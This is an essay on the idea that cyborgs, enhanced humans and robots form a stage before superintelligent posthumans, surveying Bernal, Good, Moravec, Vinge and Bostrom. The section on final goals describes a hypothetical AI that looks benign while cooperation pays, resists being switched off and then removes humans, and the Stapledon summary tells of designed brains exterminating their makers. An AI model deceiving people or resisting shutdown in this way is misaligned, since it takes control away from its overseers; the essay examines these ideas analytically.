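# Cyborgs, enhanced humans and robots as a stage before superintelligent posthumans

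## What the proposal says and what its words mean

Several writers on the future of humanity have proposed that an intermediate stage will come between people as they are now and minds far beyond the human. Its inhabitants would be cyborgs, who have artificial parts working in their bodies or brains; enhanced humans, whose abilities have been raised above the normal range by drugs, genes or devices; and robots. Posthumans, whose basic abilities would far exceed those of anyone alive today, would come later. The physicist J. D. Bernal sketched a version of this proposal in 1929, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued for another in the 1990s. The proposal combines three claims, which different people have made for different reasons.

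### Order, imagination and goals

Under the proposal, intermediate beings come before posthumans. In a loose sense this is already true and not very interesting, because a person with a heart pacemaker is a cyborg and no posthuman exists. A stronger version is worth testing: beings with more than ordinary human abilities come first, and posthumans grow out of them or arrive with their help. This version would be false if a laboratory built a vastly superhuman AI while people were still much as they are now.

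According to the proposal, we can imagine the life of an intermediate being but not that of a posthuman. In *Transhumanist Values*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares us to chimpanzees, which lack the mental capacity to understand human ambitions, philosophies or friendships. We may be just as unable to understand a radically enhanced person.

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, tests how far posthuman life can be described by asking the reader to imagine changing in steps. At first a bad knee heals, difficult material starts to make sense, and the reader gives up hours of television to play the saxophone and write a first novel. These changes are within the present human range and easy to picture. Later the reader has just turned 170, listens to music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak, and talks with friends, in a language descended from English,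 about feelings that unaugmented humans cannot have. By this point the description offers mostly comparisons, so we learn that the music is better but not what it sounds like. Bostrom concedes that farther out our ability to imagine such a life "trails off", and that we can make out only "the nearer shores of posthumanity".

According to the proposal, these beings' goals may move away from human goals as the beings become more capable. Hardly anyone argues that this change is certain.

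Any one of these claims can be true while another is false. If an AI company built a superhuman system before any enhanced humans existed, and the system's goals were incompatible with ours, the claim about order would be wrong but the worry about goals would be justified. The reverse would be true if genetically enhanced scientists came first and the posthumans they created cared about people exactly as their makers did. The claim about imagination could also fail by itself, if posthumans turned out to be something like very fast, very well-read people. But the claims about imagination and goals are in some tension, because anyone who holds that we cannot picture posthumans at all has little basis for predicting what they will want.

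### Cyborgs

The word "cyborg" comes from space medicine. Clynes and Kline (1960) coined it in *Cyborgs and Space* for astronauts whose bodies would regulate themselves with the help of built-in devices. They compared sending people into space inside a bubble of Earth's air to a fish carrying a little water with it onto land. They thought this was a mistake because the bubble bursts too easily, and that it would be better to change the body so that it could live in space.

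They insisted that the devices work without the astronaut's attention, because a man who must keep checking and adjusting machines to stay alive "becomes a slave to the machine". Their main example was a small capsule that sits inside the body and slowly releases a drug, as little as a hundredth of a millilitre a day for 200 days. Experimenters had already implanted one under the skin of rats. Adding a sensor and a controller would create a feedback loop in which the sensor reads the blood pressure, the controller compares it with a value suited to conditions in space, and the difference sets the dose. Other parts of the plan were much further off, such as a fuel cell run in reverse that would break down carbon dioxide and make breathing unnecessary.

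The devices were meant to take over the dull work of survival and leave the astronaut free "to explore, to create, to think, and to feel", not to make anyone more intelligent. Clynes and Kline did want outside control of a mind in one case. An astronaut in a psychotic episode might deny being ill and refuse medication, so they proposed that a crewmate or someone on Earth should be able to trigger the drug remotely.

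The word "cyborg" has since come to mean any living organism with artificial parts that work as part of its body or mind. This includes people with a brain-computer interface, a device that connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. Being a cyborg is different from being enhanced. A person with a pacemaker is a cyborg with ordinary abilities, while someone who took a drug that raised their memory above the human range would be enhanced but not a cyborg.

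Some writers use "cyborg" for beings with no living parts. James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, did so in his 2019 book *Novacene*. In an extract published by Nautilus as *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), he credits Clynes and Kline with the term but defines it as an organism "made of engineered materials", whereas they described a man with devices in him. Lovelock's cyborgs design and build themselves out of today's AI systems and soon become thousands, then millions, of times more intelligent than we are. He acknowledges that most people now take the word to mean part flesh, part machine. The sections below use that common meaning and discuss Lovelock's electronic beings under AI and robots.

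### Transhumans and posthumans

A transhuman is a being partway between human and posthuman, still recognisably human. The futurist FM-2030, born F. M. Esfandiary, used the word as shorthand for "transitional human". The Los Angeles Times (1989) described his book *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) as 25 self-tests accompanied by essays, meant to show readers how ready they were for fast change. Aegis (1998) quoted some of the original wording in a mailing-list post, *Re: Transhumanist Declaration*. FM-2030 compared transhumans to the first hominids to come down from the trees, and thought many of them unaware of their "bridging role in evolution". One of his tests asks whether the reader has implants or electrodes in the brain, carries portable telecommunications, is androgynous, has been to space, or has died and come back. A score above seven marks the reader as a forerunner of the posthumans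 he expected later in the 21st century.

The idea of a bridge has lasted better than FM-2030's test. In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, a guide to the movement that wants to improve human abilities through technology, Bostrom (2003) calls FM-2030's signs "of dubious validity". He sees no reason why plastic surgery or constant travel should bring anyone closer to being posthuman. He also declines to say whether people with modern medicine and computers are already transhuman, because he considers the concept too vague to settle the question. That seems right, and it is a reason to test the claim about order against particular abilities rather than the label "transhuman".

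For "posthuman" Bostrom supplies something more exact. In the 2008 essay a posthuman is a being with at least one posthuman capacity, and a posthuman capacity is a "general central capacity" that greatly exceeds the maximum any current human can reach without new technology. He lists three such capacities:

- healthspan, the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive;
- cognition, which covers memory, reasoning and attention, along with such faculties as understanding music, humour or mathematics;
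- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to situations and other people.

The standard is the best that any human can do, and slightly exceeding it is not enough, so someone slightly better at mathematics than the best living mathematician would be enhanced but not posthuman. A single capacity is enough, so a person of average intelligence who stayed vigorous for several centuries would be posthuman by this definition but not superintelligent. The proposal concerns posthumans whose minds, and not only their lifespans, exceed the human range.

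The definition also affects the claim that we fail to picture posthumans. Bostrom explains this failure by saying that, apart from long health, the essence of being posthuman is having thoughts and experiences that we cannot readily have. If that is what the word means, the claim is close to true by definition. The long-lived person of average intelligence is not hard to picture. So the claim is informative only as a prediction that minds will come to differ from ours by that much.

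In the FAQ, Bostrom allows that posthumans could be wholly synthetic AIs, improved computer copies of human minds, or biological humans after many small augmentations. The word "posthuman" doesn't imply that ordinary humans have died out. Because a wholly synthetic AI can count as posthuman, the claim about order can be tested by seeing whether such an AI arrives before enhanced people do.

### Superintelligence and the routes to it

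A superintelligence is a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in almost every field. In the FAQ, Bostrom includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, which rules out a machine that excels only at chess or proofs. He distinguishes weak from strong superintelligence, much as Vinge had in 1993. Weak superintelligence is a human-like mind that runs faster. If it ran a thousand times faster, the world around it would seem very slow. Strong superintelligence is a mind of a better kind. Speeding up a dog's brain will never produce a human intellect, and there may be kinds of cleverness that a human brain could not reach at any speed. Bostrom doubts that the distinction is sharp, since a human who lived long enough, made no errors and had enough scrap paper could in principle carry out any computation a computer can.

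The White House's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), made "super intelligence" the federal government's name for AI in general. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so it includes quite modest software. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that "superintelligence" still typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The proposal depends on this older meaning.

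People could try to reach superintelligence by building a separate AI or by improving themselves. The second approach, intelligence amplification, means raising human intelligence with tools, networks, implants or biology. Bostrom's examples include drugs, mental techniques, wearable computers, software assistants and brain implants. The proposal depends heavily on amplification because its claim about order requires amplification to produce results before separate AI does.

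Brain emulation falls between the two. An emulation, or upload, is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. In one method Bostrom describes, a machine scans the brain, perhaps slice by slice under an electron microscope, and records how its roughly hundred billion neurons connect and how strong each connection is. Researchers also need a working model of how every type of neuron turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and a computer powerful enough to run the emulation. At ordinary speed, the emulation would be a human mind in a machine, and so a plausible intermediate being, but on hardware a thousand times faster it would be a weak superintelligence.

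### Final goals and means

The claim about goals depends on a distinction between final goals and means. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A means, or instrumental goal, is something it wants because it helps with something else. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher describes an agent's final goals as its reason for being, to which it tailors everything else it does. A woman who takes the bus to see a friend, and walks when the buses stop, has changed her means but kept her goal. Final goals can change too. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. Goal drift is a gradual change in final goals, in one mind or across a population.

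Bostrom's paper defends what he calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals can be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A very intelligent system could have the sole final goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible.

Such a system could be catastrophic for humans without hating them. Computing more digits takes more computers, which need matter and energy, so the system would have reason to acquire both without limit. It would also have reason to keep itself running and to remove anything that might interfere. Humans might switch it off, and their bodies and planet are made of matter it could use. The system would cooperate with people, and could look entirely benign, as long as cooperation produced more digits than conflict. Once it expected more digits from a world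 without humans, it would act to remove them.

The same reasoning makes the claims about imagination and goals easier to reconcile. Bostrom argues that self-preservation, better technology and more resources help with almost any final goal, so we can expect a very capable agent to pursue them even if we know almost nothing about its final goal. But we cannot foresee how it would pursue them.

Many people first object that such an intelligent mind would surely see that destroying humanity is wrong. Bostrom replies that even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Stuart Armstrong, his colleague at Oxford, thought the thesis needed a fuller defence. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, he argues for a narrower version, starting from the point that superintelligent agents with essentially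 arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

Even if both are right, they have shown only that high intelligence and alien goals can go together. The proposal claims that goals may shift as abilities grow, and orthogonality alone gives no reason to expect that. That missing reason matters most for cyborgs, enhanced humans and emulations, which would start with human goals. An AI built from scratch could have the wrong goals from the beginning. Bostrom expects that an emulation might inherit the motives of the person it copies and keep some of them through later enhancement, though he warns that the copying or the enhancement could easily corrupt them.

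In the FAQ, Bostrom is fairly relaxed about living alongside enhanced people. He expects a continuum of modified and unmodified humans rather than a clean split into two hostile species, and points out that the tallest 90 percent of the population could already band together and enslave the shortest 10 percent. They don't, because a well-organised society holds together despite many such possible coalitions. The argument is good as long as the continuum lasts, so it applies to intermediate beings. It doesn't cover a being that could take over the planet alone, which Bostrom treats separately. He writes that anyone building a superintelligence should first have to make a strong case that launching it would be safer than the alternatives.

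## 1923 to 1988: mechanised humans, human and computer teams, and robot successors

In February 1923 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper on the future of science to the Heretics, a Cambridge society. *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (Haldane, 1924) presents part of it as a history essay by a "rather stupid" undergraduate 150 years later. In this essay, two scientists grow the first child outside the womb in 1951, and by 1968 France produces 60,000 such children a year. Eventually women give birth to fewer than 30 per cent of British children, and a small, carefully chosen minority of men and women become the ancestors of the next generation. Each generation makes better music and steals less than the one before. Haldane's scenario is eugenics using laboratory methods, and it would produce enhanced humans at most.

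Haldane's remarks about morals bear more directly on the proposal. He thought that almost every biological invention, such as drinking cow's milk, looks like a perversion at first, and that people later forget their disgust and defend the practice as natural. He also thought that a change in human power could make a good act bad, just as better weapons had made patriotism a danger to the whole world. So he expected values to change along with abilities, and he was hopeful about science only if people could adjust their morality to their powers.

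### Bernal's sequence

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, Bernal (1929), a crystallographer then in his twenties, thought breeding was too slow a way to change humans and proposed surgery instead. He allowed that breeding might produce as much variety in humans as it had in dogs and goldfish, or even new species, but flesh and blood would still set the limit. He argued that people had been adding foreign objects to their bodies ever since an ape-like ancestor picked up a stone, and that clothes and spectacles had continued the habit. Nearly all of these objects stayed outside the skin, and the decisive step would be to build them into living tissue. Bernal thought a modern worker's limbs had become parasites that took nine-tenths of the energy in food, while the mind needed more senses, and more machines under its control, than a body with two hands could manage.

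Bernal asked readers to take the rest as a fable. A distinguished physiologist breaks his neck, or his body wears out, and he must choose between giving up his body and dying. Bernal wrote that experimenters had already kept a dog's brain alive, and he thought this was three-quarters of the way to doing it with a person. But a brain with no link to the world would be as good as dead, so surgeons attach its nerves to electrical apparatus that carries messages in both directions. If the resulting life proves tolerable, the operation becomes the usual sequel to an ordinary life.

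In Bernal's scheme, ordinary life starts in one of Haldane's artificial wombs and lasts 60 to 120 years. People spend this stage, which he calls larval, on dancing, poetry and love-making, and some have children. The next stage is like a chrysalis, "complicated and rather unpleasant". Surgeons rework the existing organs and graft on new ones, and the patient slowly learns to perceive and move again.

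The person who emerges is a brain in a short cylinder of rigid, fibrous material. Fluid at a constant temperature surrounds the brain, and an automatic heart, lung and digestive system outside the cylinder supplies it with blood. The eyes look into an optical box that switches them between periscopes, telescopes, microscopes and television. The limbs resemble a crustacean's and range from tiny manipulators to heavy levers, and the brain can use some of them to repair its other organs. The cylinder can travel but seldom needs to, because its occupant sees, touches and handles distant things through remote equipment that other people can also use. Spare nerve connections allow new senses to be added. The person still dies, but only after 300 or perhaps 1,000 years.

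Bernal reasoned that if surgeons can join a nerve to an electrical device, they can also join it, by wire or radio, to a brain cell in someone else's head. At first such links would only pass thoughts between people working together. Later some minds would stay connected and begin to function as one organism. Each brain would keep some individuality because its internal connections would be denser than its connections to the others. When an old member died, its memories and feelings would already have passed to the other members, and a new member would take its place. Barring accidents, the compound mind would never die. Its members would specialise, some in sensing and some in looking after the rest, and a hierarchy would form.

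Finally, people learn to manufacture living material and improve on it. Synthetic tissue gradually takes over memory and reflexes, and synthetic parts replace individual brain cells. Bernal believed this would not interrupt consciousness. Hardly any of the original flesh remains. He ended with beings made of atoms scattered through space and communicating by radiation. These beings might eventually turn entirely into light, and he described whatever came after that as "out of sight".

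### What Bernal could not picture

Bernal described only one of these beings in detail: the brain in its cylinder, a person at the first stage of mechanised humanity who had been altered for scientific work. He found the final state much harder to picture because it would keep changing and improving, and because there was no reason for everyone to change in the same way. He expected many types, each specialised in a different direction. He thought people who remade themselves for beauty might take shapes beyond imagination.

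Bernal's reasons would hold even for beings no cleverer than we are, whereas Bostrom's later comparison between humans and chimpanzees depends on a gap in intelligence. Similarly, nobody in 1929 could have drawn today's cars accurately, because there are many models and the makers keep changing them. Variety and change are a weaker obstacle than incomprehension, because we can still understand each design once someone shows it to us.

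Bernal was more pessimistic about whether we could picture these beings' minds. He argued that the human mind had always evolved together with a body, and that we are badly placed to observe how closely the two depend on each other. Surgeons could therefore alter a body competently and still fail to foresee the effect on the mind. He expected people to go ahead anyway, with results that might wreck the whole organism or greatly increase its mental powers. He guessed that part of the sexual drive would go into research and a much larger part into art. Feelings would come under conscious control, letting a person call up whatever mood suited the job. He thought most people of his day would use that control to stay in permanent bliss, but that the people of the future would probably have discovered that happiness is not the purpose of life. Beyond these guesses, he wrote, the psychology of the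 completely mechanised being "must remain a mystery".

He also stated the idea of goal drift, writing that "becoming different we desire something new". This did not alarm him, because he thought that a civilisation which always wanted the same things would have stopped developing. He doubted that an educated Athenian would have regarded modern life as a worthy result of his efforts. Bernal separately considered whether altered people would still care about unaltered ones, when he asked whether humanity would stay one species.

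### Whether humanity would split

Bernal gave his scheme, or something like it, about an even chance of happening. He doubted that all of humanity would take part, noting that more fish stayed in the sea than ever left it. He argued that past aristocracies had never separated permanently from everyone else because they differed only on the surface and were not moving further ahead, so the rest of society caught up. A scientific elite that altered its own bodies would be different on both counts. Bernal expected the scientists and those who thought like them, "ten per cent. or so" of the world's population, to change. He did not derive either estimate from anything.

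Bernal saw two forces holding the species together. The first is that scientists need outsiders as technical workers and as a source of talent, and must recruit from ever wider circles until someone can tell from an infant or an egg that it will become a genius. The second is that scientists feel they belong with everyone else. He wrote that they believe they are serving humanity whether they are inventing submarines or the depth charges that sink them, and would be shocked at the suggestion that they were founding a new species.

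But he expected both forces to weaken. Scientific institutions would control their own large funds and might become almost independent states, running experiments that the public could no longer judge. Bernal was a Marxist, and he thought this was most likely in a future Soviet state, where scientists would gradually become the government. They would come to identify with the progress of science more than with any class or nation, or with humanity as a whole, and schools would teach everyone else to respect scientific values above moral or political ones. Once it began, the surgery would also create a physical barrier between altered and unaltered people. The majority, living in peace and plenty, might leave the "fanatical but useful people" alone until it was too late to stop them.

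Bernal admitted that he had felt distaste while imagining the bodily changes, and he thought most people would feel it even about the milder ones. He said that whether opponents succeeded would depend on whether public hostility grew faster than the power of those making the changes, but that so far the people with the machines had always won.

Bernal considered two endings for a divided humanity. If the planet had no room for both groups, the altered people would reduce the numbers of the others "in self-defense" until the survivors no longer seriously inconvenienced them. If the altered people had moved into space, they could leave Earth to the old humanity and manage it as a zoo, so skilfully that its inhabitants would not know they were being kept for observation and experiment. Bernal remarked that the zoo should please both sides, since the scientists would get their knowledge and the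 humanists their good life on Earth. However, the safety of the humans in the zoo would depend on their keepers continuing to want them.

Bostrom argues that modified and unmodified people could coexist peacefully because they would form a continuum, with no clear line along which to fight. That argument does not apply to Bernal's surgery, after which a person either has a body or is a brain in a cylinder, and the altered group controls the technology. Bernal's argument is weakest where it assumes that a tenth of humanity would want the operation and that the procedure would not spread further, even though the advantages of earlier elites had spread.

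### Stapledon's Great Brains

Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) contains an early story of designed successors who destroy their makers. In the chapter *Man Remakes Himself*, a human species of the far future called the Third Men tries to produce a giant brain by selective breeding and by manipulating germ cells, fertilised eggs and growing embryos. The project splits them into two parties and causes centuries of intermittent war. After several thousand years they grow a brain twelve feet across, with an electric pump for a heart, but it goes mad and dies after four years.

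Four centuries later they succeed. The new brain fills a ferroconcrete turret forty feet in diameter, its cells spread through thousands of heated pigeonholes. It needs almost fifty years to reach the level of a bright adolescent, but only another ten to learn everything its makers know. They had stunted the body and the lower parts of the brain so that the cerebral hemispheres could grow. It therefore has curiosity and a love of building things, but no anger, tenderness or fellow feeling. At first it takes no interest in society, but later it begins to solve social problems for amusement. People come to rely on its advice, and it becomes an absolute ruler that understands its subjects about as well as a skilful trainer understands animals.

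After about three thousand years, the brain has some ten thousand others like itself built to help with its research. Their work eventually stalls. They plan to multiply their number a thousandfold and order the slaughter of all useless animals to free resources. The Third Men, who revere animals, rebel. To defeat the brains, they need only cut the power cables or stop delivering food, and some of the Great Brains do starve. But the others have secretly bred a race of telepathically controlled slaves, and use them to kill all the other Third Men except a few specimens kept in cages. The brains then find that they are no nearer to the ultimate truth they were seeking.

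The Great Brains kill their makers because the makers rebel and could shut them down, and they exterminate the animals because animals use up resources. Bostrom later gave the same two motives, removing a threat and gaining resources, for expecting trouble from a machine whose only goal was to calculate pi. But the Great Brains' goals hardly drift. The first successful brain already lacks any concern for others, and this defect becomes dangerous as the brains gain power. Stapledon seems to have blamed the design, because the Great Brains later plan their own successors, the Fifth Men, whom *Last and First Men (3)* (Stapledon, 2026, serialised by HiLobrow) describes as essentially normal human organisms.

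### Unaltered people with better machines

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in a note on Bernal's passage signed CRS, calls the case for the mechanised man "balderdash". He argues that ordinary people could control flexible machinery just as easily without entering Bernal's cylinder, and that the person inside would have the same brain as before and so the same mental limits. He expects that person to think worse, because the brain evolved together with the body, and fever and drink show how badly a disturbed body affects thought. If humans need to go on evolving, Shalizi adds, their tools can evolve instead while their bodies stay as they are.

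Bernal had anticipated part of this objection. He accepted that the first altered people might perform worse than healthy ones, but said they would still be better off than dead. That is a reason for a dying physiologist to have the operation, but not for anyone else. Bernal also replied that the limits of human physiology and psychology would sooner or later hold back development, and that the mechanised man would then have the advantage. Shalizi's point about the unchanged brain is a good answer to that, at least for the cylinder stage. It does not apply to the compound minds or the synthetic brain cells, where the brain itself changes and a person with a control panel could not keep up. The objection therefore rules out Bernal's first stage as a step upwards but not the later stages, though it leaves no obvious way to reach them.

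Three decades after Bernal's essay, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider planned a future in which people's tools would improve without any change to their bodies. Licklider (1960) took the title of *Man-Computer Symbiosis* from biology. His example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, whose larva feeds inside the tree's ovary. Neither species can do without the other, and he wanted people and computers to depend on each other in the same way. He contrasted this with older machines that only extended a human arm or eye, and with half-automated systems in which people did whatever engineers had failed to automate.

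His evidence came from a study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. For example, he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures before he could see the answer, which then took a few seconds. He was also embarrassed to notice that he often chose problems because the clerical work was manageable. A record of one person can't show that the 85 per cent figure holds for anyone else, but his plan depends only on the much safer assumption that a lot of technical work is clerical.

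In Licklider's partnership, people would set the goals, ask the questions, form hypotheses, judge results and handle rare events that nobody had programmed for. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and look up facts. In 1960, however, a user prepared a problem in full, handed it to a programmer and waited, perhaps for a week. Licklider pointed out that this would be useless for directing a battle. He wanted people to be able to think with a computer as they would with a colleague. A large computer was too fast and too expensive for one person, so many users would have to share it. He imagined a network of "thinking centers" within 10 or 15 years.

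Licklider conceded, partly to avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. A program by Herbert Gelernter was already proving theorems in plane geometry about as fast as Brooklyn high school students, and making similar mistakes. But Licklider predicted a fairly long interim in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances.

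Licklider took his dates from an Air Force study group, which estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980, twenty years away. If engineers took five years to develop the partnership, people could use it for fifteen years, from 1965, before machines overtook it. Licklider added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", so the interim could end anywhere from 1975 to 2465. A range that wide gives almost no information about timing, so all that remains of the forecast is that partnership would come before independent machines. The interim ran decades past 1980, as a later section describes.

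This order resembles the one in the proposal, but nobody's brain or body changes in Licklider's interim, so it contains no new kind of being. People's intelligence is amplified by a desk, a screen and a good program. He still thought those years would be the most creative in history. He wrote little about goals. People would set them, "at least in the early years", but he did not say who would set them later.

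### Good's intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave a reason why the period after Licklider's interim might arrive suddenly. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, suggested having a sufficiently good machine design a better one, which would set off an "explosion" and hand all the problems of science to machines. Good (1962) described the steps before that point. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, and a baby Newton only a little more than that. They would educate the baby Newton, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine.

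The best-known version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

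By definition, a machine that surpasses us at everything surpasses us at machine design. But the explosion follows only if each improvement does not make the next one too much harder to find. Suppose the first redesign adds 100 units of ability, the second 50, the third 25 and so on. The machines keep improving forever, but the total gain never reaches 200. Good did not show that the gains would hold up or grow, so "unquestionably" is too strong. Even a series that levels off could end far above human ability, though, which would be enough to produce posthuman minds.

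Good expected unenhanced people to build the first ultraintelligent machine. He thought engineers would need to understand the human brain better, and he expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He considered it more probable than not that it would be built within the twentieth century. It was not, but his argument does not depend on the date.

Good was as reticent as Bernal about what would come next. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, changing society in "an unimaginable way", and asked who he was to guess what principles they would use. Here the obstacle to imagination really is intelligence, since the designers would know things that we do not.

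In 1959 Good wrote that the explosion could end in a utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. His 1965 remark about the last invention, which Vinge (1993) quotes in full in *Technological Singularity*, includes the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is awkward because, if we need the machine's advice to control it, we have to trust that advice before we have control. Yet the 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

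### Moravec's mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University combined the machine successors with a way for humans to join them. He did this in a book, *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988), and in an article adapted from it, *After Life* (Moravec, 1989). Good had given no estimate of the computing power that a mind requires, and Moravec worked one out from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. About a million fibres carry its output to the brain, each reporting some ten results a second, and a computer vision program needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result. This gives

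$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second.}$$

The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec used 10,000 as a compromise between these ratios and estimated the brain's computing power at $10^{13}$ instructions per second, a million times that of a desk computer at the time.

Computing power per dollar had grown a thousandfold every twenty years, so a millionfold gain would take forty years and put human-level hardware in a personal computer by the late 2020s. The compromise factor is a guess, but if the true figure were ten times higher or lower, the date would move by only about seven years. The software was more uncertain. Moravec hoped to get it by building robots that could see, move and learn, and adding abilities in roughly the order animals had evolved them.

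Moravec had little interest in enhanced humans as an intermediate stage. He argued that genetic engineers might design people with better brains, but those brains would still consist of protein and neurons. Neurons switch less than a thousand times a second, while computer components already switched billions of times. A genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot". The comparison of speeds proves less than Moravec suggests, because by his own estimate a brain made of these slow neurons had 10,000 times the power of the fastest commercial supercomputer. It does support the claim that machines have more room to improve. He also rejected moving a human brain into a robot body, an idea close to Bernal's cylinder. He wrote that this would solve most physical problems but leave the worst handicap, the brain's fixed intelligence.

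So he proposed to move the mind out of the brain. In *After Life* the procedure goes layer by layer, though later writers often describe it as replacing neurons one by one. The patient stays awake while a robot surgeon opens the skull and places a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres, map their chemistry and record the pulses between neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a thorough knowledge of how human brains work to write a program that simulates the layer. The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match the tissue's almost perfectly.

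The patient then gets a button that, while held down, makes electrodes override the living layer and feed the simulation's signals to the rest of the brain. The patient presses and releases it several times and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the unused tissue, and moves down to the next layer. At the end the skull is empty and the whole mind runs on a computer. The surgeon withdraws the hand, the old body dies, and after a moment of darkness the patient wakes in a new one. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, another telling of the operation, the surgeon works on clumps of about 100 neurons, which is closer to the popular description.

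The button in Moravec's procedure is an ingenious but limited test. If the simulation sends the right signals, the rest of the brain will behave as before and the patient will report that nothing has changed, even if some experience has disappeared. The test is also short, so it could miss errors in slow processes such as learning. The procedure shows how a brain might be emulated without any single moment at which the patient seems to die. It doesn't settle whether the emulation is the patient, and Moravec makes that question harder by allowing several copies to run at once.

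Moravec described in detail how such a person would change. The emulation can run a thousand times faster, which gives it time to research whether to catch a falling object before the object lands. A human mind would find this unbearably dull, so one of the first things the person changes is how soon boredom sets in. Longer trains of thought then require more short-term memory. Long-term memory must also grow, because the person now experiences a month of events as almost a century. Later the person starts to exchange memories and skills with others, and since other people always have some better ones, most of the person's memories eventually come from elsewhere. Each change solves a problem that the previous one created, and the person has a sensible reason for making it at the time. The person never decides to become someone else, but by the end, Moravec wrote, "life, death, and identity"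 have lost their present meaning. This is a more specific account of how goals could drift than Bernal's remark about new desires, although Moravec was describing changes in personality and did not single out final goals.

His account also differs from Bernal's in the order of events. Robots are the intermediate stage, superhuman machines follow, and humans join late, if at all. When humans do join, a robot performs the operation, and they want it because they do not wish to spend a long life listening to ultra-intelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby talk.

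Moravec did not think most of what matters would be lost if people stayed behind. Humans pass on culture as well as genes, and in *Mind Children* he argued that machines would eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without our help. Culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA would be "out of a job". He wrote that the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and expected the world that followed to differ from ours as much as living things differ from the lifeless chemistry before them. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he later advised people to give these descendants every advantage and to "bow out when we can no longer contribute", though he thought people could probably arrange a comfortable retirement first.

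According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, the last two humans in John W. Campbell's story *The Last Evolution* (1932) already console themselves that the machines are the children of men. The idea still appeals to some people who work on AI. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a Silicon Valley dinner where, one guest recalled, the host told a party of AI workers that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically.

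How reassuring the word "children" is depends on what the robots inherit. Human children usually get the capacity for sympathy from their parents' genes, but Moravec's robots would need an engineer to build it in. In *After Life*, he suggested that a robot could model other beings' mental states, and that a module that sent out a trouble signal whenever the model showed distress would train the robot to behave kindly. A manufacturer could leave that module out, and Moravec expected manufacturers to face competition that slower products might not survive.

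## 1993 to 1998: Vinge's case for enhancement first, and whether posthumans can be pictured

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He argued that improving people could be the easier way to a superhuman mind. Five years earlier, Moravec had dismissed the improved human brain as a dead end.

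### Four routes and a range of dates

Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large network and its users might "wake up" together. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the person could reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Only the last two routes pass through cyborgs or enhanced humans. The first doesn't require people to change, and in the second they stay as they are but become parts of something larger.

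All but the biological route depended directly on better computers, which had been improving steadily for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been promising greater-than-human intelligence for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He still thought the range reasonable in notes he added in 2003 to a later version of the essay, *Technological Singularity*.

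The dates depended on estimates of the brain's computing power. At a 1992 workshop at the computer company Thinking Machines, most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware to match the brain was 10 to 40 years away. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the machines of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of $10^{10}$. At Moravec's rate of a thousandfold every twenty years, closing that gap would take about 67 years, until 2059. Vinge thought that hardware progress might level off before then and the Singularity might never happen. By 2003 he considered software the stronger objection, because people might have all the computing power they needed and still fail to organise it.
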